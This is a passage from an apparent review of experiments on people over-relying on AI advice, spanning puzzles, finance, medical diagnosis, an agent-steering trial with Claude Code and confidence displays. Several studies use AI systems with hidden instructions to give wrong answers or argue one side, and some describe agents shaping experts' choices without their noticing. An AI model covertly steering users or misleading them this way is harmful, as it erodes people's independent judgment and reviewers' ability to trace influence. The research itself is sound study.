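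In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each attempted seven puzzles. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants opened it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

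People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own answer.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, so some participants would have given them anyway. The experiment did not record what participants would have answered before consulting the chatbot, so these participants cannot be identified. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% means that in about 27% of those cases it led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

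The label also describes a state of mind that the experiment didn't observe. A participant who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Some differences between participants do suggest that scrutiny mattered. The odds of following wrong advice were about three-quarters lower with each additional standard deviation on a short intelligence test, and about 3.5 times as high with each additional standard deviation of trust in AI.

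A later experiment with 450 online participants tested payment and feedback together. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group received neither. Every participant also solved one of the seven puzzles without the chatbot, at a random point in the sequence.

| | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
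| Overruled the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Overruled the chatbot when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback made people better at telling good advice from bad, since they overruled more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. The same people received both, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Wrong advice still lowered paid participants' scores by about 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points in the control group, although that difference could be due to chance. They solved far more puzzles than the control group even without the chatbot, so its mistakes could lower their scores more.

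### Advice that conflicts with a person's own evidence

An earlier experiment, described in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), tested whether people would follow an AI against their own reading of a situation. Participants played a two-player game in which partners changed every round. The first player either keeps a sum of money or hands it all to the second, which triples it. The second player then either keeps everything or returns half. If the first player hands over £10, they get back either £15 or nothing, so they gain on average only if the chance of a return is above two-thirds.

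In one round, the experimenters give the player who moves first advice based on their new partner's past decisions, and present it as coming from either an expert or an AI. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, report that merely knowing the advice came from an AI caused people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed others. For example, a player who wrongly keeps the £10 denies their partner any share of the £30.

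The researchers treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, since nobody can know in advance what a partner will do. That standard is debatable, because advice is useful only when it sometimes differs from what a person would have done anyway. Schreck and colleagues point out that players had received no earlier advice that could have shown that the AI's judgment was better than theirs, though they may have brought expectations from using AI elsewhere. The better argument for calling this overtrust is that the AI based its advice on the partner's past decisions, which the players had also seen. It could have interpreted those decisions better than the players did, but it had no other information.

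Financial advice allows a clearer test because an experimenter can offer a choice with the same right answer for everyone. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's tool and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

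### How far selected errors exaggerate the problem

Experiments that use only questions the AI gets wrong show how people respond to errors, but estimating the harm in everyday use also requires knowing how often errors occur. If a system is wrong once in 50 answers and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they follow 16 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers. They would have got some of those 16 questions wrong without the system, and it will have helped them with other questions.

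In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people had used it in the same way whatever its overall accuracy, access to it would have improved their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. They would have solved about 51% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was right half the time and 69% with one that was right 95% of the time, compared with 46% alone. Copying the chatbot's answers led to many errors in the experiment, but it would have helped considerably if the chatbot had been good.

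Some other AI systems also do much better on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three newer models and printed the replies. All three gave a wrong answer about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the other five questions correctly under the marking scheme. Someone who copied either of them would have scored 83%, three times the score of the participants who worked without AI. The researchers say they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

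Readers have sometimes missed this distinction. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) classifies the study as a case of direct harm, although participants lost a few cents on film trivia that the researchers had picked to make the model fail. The document is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official views.

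Selecting for errors means that participants see more of them, but not necessarily that they follow a larger share of them. The film questions were hard for people as well as for the model, so participants had little knowledge to check its answers against, which probably made them copy more. Frequent errors may have made them copy less, at least where they found out about the errors. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, raise the concern that long series of decisions may make participants complacent, but this is unlikely to explain much here because participants answered only six or seven questions.

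In experiments that include good advisers, people can also make the opposite mistake and rely on advice too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes experiments in which 89 participants dealt with seven artificial advisers, some more accurate than the participants and some less. The participants made less use of the advice than they could have.

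### Confidence and unused knowledge

Participants who can't tell which answers are wrong can reasonably follow all of them if they expect the assistant to be right more often than they are. The results from Bhattacharya and colleagues support this reasoning, because a poor AI stopped lowering participants' accuracy once they knew how poor it was.

The defence also helps explain the film results. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer. If they made a mistake, it was being so confident, though that confidence would have been modest with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

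But payment also affected how many questions people got right, which is hard to explain under this defence. Gaining or losing 10 cents doesn't change which answer is most likely to be correct. If unpaid participants had already weighed the AI's answer against everything they knew, payment should have led them to decline more often without giving more right answers. Instead, right answers in Experiment 4 rose from 7% to 14%, although everyone saw the same kind of advice. Paid participants might have looked the answers up, which the researchers didn't record. However, people without AI had the same reason to look them up, and payment didn't improve their accuracy in Experiments 3 and 4. It is more likely that unpaid participants copied wrong answers to some questions they could have answered themselves.

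That may have been a sensible way to save effort, since mistakes had no consequences for them, but it doesn't explain their confidence. A person who copies an answer to save effort still has to decide how likely it is to be right, and these participants didn't know the assistant's past accuracy or which model it was. They also almost never treated a question as too obscure for it. Someone who expects an assistant to be wrong a quarter of the time should suspect that the errors fall mostly on certain questions, such as one about the vehicle in a little-known Italian comedy. Yet unpaid participants with AI in Experiments 2 to 4 declined to answer only 1% or 2% of the time, while those without AI declined 17% to 35% of the time.

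It is even harder to argue that people couldn't have known the advice was wrong in the experiments with puzzles and funds. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and get $1.20. When Shaw and Nave's participants had payment and feedback, they overruled wrong answers more than five times as often as right ones, so many of them could evidently tell the difference. Even then they followed 58% of the wrong answers, although the feedback should have shown them that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. They had little time to learn this, since they could use the chatbot on only six puzzles. But it no longer helped them overall. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles with access to it and 64.2% without.

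In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. If half the chatbot's answers were right, their accuracy would have risen by only about half as much. People who worked alone were already overconfident by about 20 points, so the chatbot added to existing overconfidence. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the system is statistically superior, but say people may not know when or why they have deferred. If so, people may mistake the AI's answer for something they worked out themselves and see no reason to check it.

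The drop in refusals could have several causes, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not try to separate. People may trust the AI, they may feel that a ready-made answer makes guessing less risky, or a fluent reply may stop them from noticing their own doubt. The researchers also did not test whether refusals would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. If refusals did, most of the extra answers would be correct, but people would also stop declining the few questions on which the AI was wrong.

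## Experiments with doctors and data analysts

The people who answered film questions and puzzles often had little knowledge to check the AI against. Doctors and professional analysts have much more, so a wrong suggestion should conflict more often with what they already see, and they may know which suggestions to doubt. But if people miss errors mainly because they have stopped paying attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, expertise may not help much.

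### Wrong suggestions for radiologists and family doctors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and some of the later ones were deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, these rates fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

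Experience therefore helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the two groups was almost 26 points when the suggestions were wrong and less than three points when they were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed the larger gap.

The experiment compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The groups were also small. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't yet show how large or lasting the effects are.

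Training doctors to understand AI doesn't seem to eliminate over-reliance on it. In one trial that Sánchez appraises, erroneous advice from an AI model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial. It says the trial was randomised and that physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. A trial of trained physicians can show that training doesn't remove this bias, but it would need an untrained group to show whether training reduces it.

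In an experiment in Sweden, doctors and medical students gave their own diagnoses before they saw any advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people, 181 of them family doctors or trainees in family medicine and 78 of them medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection.

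They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with a probability for each diagnosis. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, but participants thought they came from an AI. The diagnosis with the highest probability was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| | Students | Up to 5 years' clinical work | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
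|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Right on all photographs, alone | 64% | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| Right on all photographs, with advice | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Right on the three with wrong advice, alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Right on the three with wrong advice, with advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Right first answers given up after wrong advice | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
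| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

In Hedman and colleagues' data, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on the three photographs with wrong advice, more than any other group's. This contradicts the paper's statement that incorrect suggestions did not mislead these physicians.

The claim seems to rest on a ratio that the paper calls automation bias. Across all participants, the ratio matches the number of right first answers that people gave up after wrong advice (174) divided by the number they kept (148), which is about 1.2. The paper treats only ratios above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the most experienced physicians had a ratio of 0.9. But at that ratio, they still gave up almost half of their right first answers after wrong advice.

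Some of those changes had nothing to do with the advice. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI agreed, the participant still changed to a wrong answer 9% of the time. Such changes were probably more common on the three photographs with wrong advice, because these were harder. Participants' first answers to them were right 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others.

The last two rows suggest that experienced physicians were somewhat better than students at telling good advice from bad. They corrected more of their errors and gave up fewer of their right answers (47% against 58%). The evidence is thin, though. Those percentages come from only about 57 and 77 answers, so the gap could be chance. Years of clinical work are also a poor measure of how many eardrums a doctor has examined.

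### Good advice that doctors did not use

The Swedish participants also made the opposite mistake of not following correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 51% of the time. Even the most experienced group scored only 80% with the advice, but would have scored 86% by always accepting the AI's most probable diagnosis.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists were similarly reluctant to rely on AI, giving its predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of that reading, an error called correlation neglect.

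These two mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose half of the patients who come for a scan have pneumonia. The radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30% and the AI puts it at 80%, each using separate evidence. Combining the two correctly gives 63%. A radiologist who counts the AI's evidence at half strength gets 46%, and may send home someone who probably has pneumonia.

For another patient, the radiologist and the AI both put the chance at 80%, based on the same shadow in the same image. The AI's reading adds nothing, so the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who counts that reading as separate evidence, even at half strength, arrives at 89%. This radiologist adjusts too little when the AI disagrees, and also becomes too confident when it agrees.

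Doctors may also gain little from a language model that is better at diagnosis than they are. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors had to work out what was wrong from a written case. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model didn't bring the doctors up to its score, perhaps because they rejected good answers or because they asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

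This is consistent with the mammography experiment. A doctor who follows the AI about half the time, whether or not it is right, will accept many wrong suggestions and reject many good ones. The Swedish participants came close to this, giving up 54% of their right answers when the advice was wrong and correcting 51% of their wrong answers when it was right.

Expertise protects doctors only if it helps them tell the two kinds of case apart. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* who followed worthless labels could not use their expertise this way, because the disease was invented and they had no knowledge of it.

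### An agent whose preference depends on a coin flip

A panel of specialists had settled the right diagnosis for every eardrum, but many expert decisions have no single right answer because more than one choice is defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in this kind of work, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

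KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the 50 participants as practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's threshold for extending it was a productivity rise of about 3% to 4%.

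Each analyst had to make four choices, and Turner (2026) lists some of the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could define productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. To compare farms that used the service with farms that didn't, they could adjust for existing differences between them or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the service, and how to weight the data.

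For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

In this design, analysts can agree with their agents by coincidence. Even if every analyst preferred yield per hectare, only about half of the agents would argue for it, so analysts who ignored their agents would still agree with them about 50% of the time.

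The analysts agreed with the agent's recommendations 86% of the time across the four analytical choices. This rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% without regard to it, matching its recommendation in half of those. The agent had effective authority over most of the analysis, as judged by whether the analysts' choices change when the recommendation changes and the case stays the same.

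The influence was strong on all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the farms covered.

Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued for one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 60% of them switched when the agent argued for the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% is how often people changed their minds anyway, so most of the switching was a response to the agent.

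Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to measure. Each is the difference, in percentage points, that the agent's preference made.

| Effect of the agent's preference | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching from a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
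| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that participants' research experience, self-rated expertise, education and level of trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. All of them were practitioners, so the trial can't show whether complete beginners would have followed the agent even more.

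### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports one-tailed p-values of 0.037 in a simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for some characteristics of the participants. One-tailed tests count only effects in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would usually give values about twice as high, so the direct effect on the recommendation could well be chance.

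By that stage, however, the agent had already influenced the estimate that the analysts would compare with the threshold. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 5% but also raises operating costs per hectare by 3%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2%. The service passes the threshold if the analyst measures yield per hectare but fails if the analyst measures yield per unit of cost. If a coin flip determined the measure, it also determined the recommendation, even if the analyst applied the threshold without the agent's help.

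One result fits this explanation. From the agents' preferences alone, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% may be partly luck, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and had few recommendations to predict. If it holds up in a larger trial, the 17-point effect greatly understates how much the agent shaped the final advice.

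### What analysts said about their decisions

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the survey rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on people who considered the recommendation their own as on people who said the agent had played the leading role. According to Mediafax, participants who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

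When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Someone justifying the use of difference-in-differences will normally explain its advantages without naming the textbook where they first read about them, so leaving out the agent doesn't mean participants were concealing its influence. Experienced analysts may also have known some of these arguments already.

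The figures are more worrying for anyone reviewing such work, because a manager who read the justifications would find sound reasons in the analyst's own words and, in most cases, no sign that an agent had supplied them. Asking analysts whether the decision was theirs wouldn't help much either, since their answers had little to do with how much the agent had influenced them.

### Strengthened preferences and a self-selected comparison group

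The researchers made the agents' preferences strong so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may have a weaker preference, or mention the alternatives without being asked. The 86% therefore shows how much influence a one-sided agent can have, and everyday influence may be lower. Participants also worked for only a single session on invented data, with no real farm at risk, so they had less reason to question a reasonable suggestion than they would at work.

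Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from seeing the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. KIberblick points out that the researchers here registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That weakens the safeguard, but effects of 72 and 53 points are too large for a convenient choice of analysis to be a likely explanation. Such a choice could more easily explain the weaker results for the final recommendation.

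Another 11 analysts did the task without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. If the agent caused this difference, going along with its preferences might be acceptable in exchange for fewer errors. But the 11 had chosen to work without it and had less experience on average, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the agent. The main result doesn't have this problem, because the agent's preferences were assigned by coin flip among the 50 who used it.

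Anthropic was also studying its own product. The company has an interest in showing that its agent saves time and prevents errors, and perhaps also in appearing to investigate the risks. It has less obvious reason to exaggerate how easily its agent can steer experts. Outside researchers could resolve this concern by repeating the trial, preferably using agents from several developers with their ordinary preferences.

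### Over-reliance without a right answer

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definition of over-reliance assumes a ground truth. In their trial, both options were defensible in each of the four analytical choices, so by that definition nobody over-relied on the agent, not even analysts who would have chosen the other option if the random assignment had gone the other way. Without a ground truth, the researchers also could not calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

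The trial could still measure influence, meaning how much more often people chose an option because the agent favoured it. But influence doesn't show that anyone relied on the agent too much. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by using the one the agent has already prepared.

An analyst who rejects the agent's preference may be following a personal one that is no better founded. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes how, when several analyses are defensible, prior beliefs influence which one researchers choose, so their findings tend to match what they already believed.

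The strongest reason for concern is that a choice between defensible methods can change the conclusion without the reader knowing. In the farming example, an honest report would say that the service passes the threshold by one measure and fails by the other. This suggests a way to judge over-reliance without a ground truth. An analyst relies too much on an agent when they let it make a choice that could change the conclusion and don't consider the alternative. An analyst who used the agent's measure without thinking about the other one has over-relied, even though the measure is defensible, but would not have if they had tested both first.

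Applying the standard requires a record of the alternatives the analyst considered, since the finished report may not show them. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes experiments in which AI agents with different prior beliefs analysed data. Many of their final reports passed a methodological review even though the agents had searched selectively for results.

The coin flips gave different agents different preferences, so their influence tended to cancel out across the trial. In ordinary use, many teams may work with the same model and receive the same suggestion, which could shift their analyses in the same direction without any single analyst noticing.

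If ten teams each choose between two defensible methods, and their preferences are independent and evenly split, the chance that all ten choose the same one is only 0.2%. If all ten use an agent that favours the same method, and each has an 86% chance of following it, the chance that they all agree rises to about 22%. A minister who took ten matching reports as independent confirmation would be committing correlation neglect. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

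### Whether being persuaded counts as deference

An analyst who hears a case for difference-in-differences, thinks it through and is convinced has used their own judgment rather than deferring. TecnoAndroid objects to alarming summaries of the trial on similar grounds, arguing that following convincing and methodologically sensible reasoning doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence.

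Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Participants repeated the agent's arguments, which is consistent with both. A persuaded analyst would naturally give the argument that persuaded them, but an analyst who accepted the suggestion without much thought could also repeat the agent's argument when asked for a reason.

A further experiment could separate judging the agent's arguments from deferring to the agent by varying the arguments. Some analysts would get a good argument for the agent's preference, some a poor one, and others only the recommendation. Analysts who judge the arguments should follow the good one more often, while analysts who defer should follow the agent about equally often in all three groups. Jones and colleagues made part of this comparison with members of the public, who followed full conversations more often than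 one-line hints. The arguments clearly had an effect, but the assistant was arguing for false answers, so a fluent argument may persuade people whether or not it is good.

Even an analyst who is persuaded by good arguments can lose effective authority over the conclusion. A judge who hears only the prosecution may consider its case carefully and convict without deferring to anyone. But if the judge would have acquitted after hearing only the defence, whoever chose which lawyer to admit has decided the verdict. In the experiment, a coin flip decided which side the analyst heard. With an ordinary AI agent, the side depends on preferences the model acquired in training, which its developer may not have chosen or even noticed.

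A judge persuaded by a lawyer would have much more reason to call the verdict their own after hearing both sides. According to 凤凰网, the researchers similarly suggest that an agent could present the strongest arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, however, since 60% of the participants who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent argued for the other.

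## Tests of confidence displays, explanations and review procedures

Researchers have tested several remedies for over-reliance, including asking for the user's view first, showing how confident the system is, explaining its answers, and adapting the display to how much the user trusts it. A good remedy should help people accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice. If it only makes them more suspicious of an accurate system, they will give more wrong answers.

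### What a confidence score can tell an operator

A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. The scores are calibrated if they match actual results, for example if 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. This calibration is a property of the system, unlike trust calibration, which also depends on the operator's attitude.

Calibrated scores aren't always useful. A system that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers. Suppose a second system, equally accurate overall, marks half its answers 95% and half 65%, and both figures are correct. An operator who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case can follow the system on the first half and keep their own answers on the second. They will get 85% right, compared with 80% if they always follow the system.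 But if the system overstated its confidence and marked the second half 80%, the operator would follow it there too and get only 80% right overall.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to accurate and misleading confidence labels. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles the label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on the remaining five it was "moderately confident".

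The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The paper calls the fitting labels calibrated, but they were much more informative than ordinary calibrated scores. When a calibrated system gives answers a confidence of 80%, a fifth of them are wrong, and users can't tell which from the score. In the experiment's "calibrated" set, high confidence always meant a right answer. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what a real system with calibrated scores would achieve.

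Participants saw both kinds of label in one sequence, without knowing which to believe. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from ratios in the paper.

| | AI "highly confident" | AI "slightly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers given up after wrong advice | 32% | 12% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 65% | 14% |

People who follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice will do well when the confidence labels match the advice's accuracy and badly when they don't, even if they never notice the difference. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants did sense the difference, because they rated advice with matching labels as more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the gap is small, and the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, so the puzzles may explain it.

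### Warning people about misleading scores

Developers who can't fix a system's confidence scores could warn its users instead. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people did correctly about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

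Participants first practised on ten photographs. During practice they learned whether each of their answers was right, and afterwards they learned how accurate the AI had been. They then judged 30 more photographs without learning the answers. In the second experiment, they also read beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

| | Stated confidence 60% | Stated confidence 70% | Stated confidence 80% |
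|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no warning | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, warning and feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Misuse rate, no warning | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Misuse rate, warning and feedback | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse rate, no warning | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Disuse rate, warning and feedback | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
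| Gain in accuracy, warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

The misuse rate seems to be the share of adopted advice that was wrong, and the disuse rate seems to be the share of rejected advice that was right. Other interpretations don't fit the adoption figures.

Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence without a warning, compared with 74% of those given a warning and feedback. The warned group adopted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. They trusted the AI's answers less as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. Ideally, they would have subtracted about ten points from each score and otherwise used the advice as before.

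The wording of the warning may have encouraged them to overcorrect. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues did not test a warning that gave the correct gap. They also tested the warning in a separate experiment instead of randomly assigning participants to see it or not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

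People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence score. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge whether the AI was "correct" only from its score. They learned the answer immediately after each of 50 trials.

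When the AI's confidence scores were too high, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the scores were too low, it rose from 62% to 88%, about the same as with undistorted scores (62% to 86%). A fourth group saw reversed scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials.

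Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

In this model, b is the person's baseline trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. After each trial, the person adjusts both values by an amount that depends on how surprising the outcome was. In the group with the overconfident AI, the fitted values imply that participants at first took a score of 60% to mean the AI was about 70% likely to be right, and by the end took it to mean about 32%. The true figure was about 1%, so they had learned to reject such answers but still overestimated how often they were right.

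Learning was unusually easy in this experiment because the scores separated right from wrong answers so sharply that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the trials correctly. Smaller distortions take much longer to notice. A system that is right 70% of the time will get at least eight out of ten cases right about 38% of the time, so ten outcomes aren't enough to show that an average score of 80% is too high. Many operators also wait months to learn the outcomes or never learn them.

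### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

A language model's reply may contain several claims, some more doubtful than others, and a single score can't show which ones to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three uncertainty displays with different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a reply from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the replies were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the argument, or shading behind each word, with darker shading for greater uncertainty. Everyone could open links in the reply or search the web before choosing between two answers.

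None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it. Shading the words to show the model's uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%), with no measurable difference between the two increases.

Scores for each step had a different effect, reducing how often participants checked the AI's answers. Those who saw the scores opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One said checking was unnecessary because the tool had already summarised the key information. Participants who saw the scores still searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), but this did not lead to more right answers.

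The displays differed in how confidence was measured as well as in their level of detail. The shading showed the probability the model had assigned to each word, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence. A model can split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when the medical fact is not in doubt, or assign a high probability to a false drug name. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and display. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to know whether the level of detail, the method or the display caused the results.

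### Explanations and answering first

Explanations are supposed to help operators notice faulty reasoning. But according to the research summary in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they can increase reliance without helping people and AI do better together than either would alone. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

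Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, think this happens because people form a general rule about when to follow the AI and rarely work through each explanation. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The researchers therefore tested cognitive forcing, or interrupting quick decisions so that people have to think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

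Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. These three forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two immediate designs, but people still followed some wrong suggestions they would have avoided working alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The forcing designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an average improvement may not show that some operators still need help.

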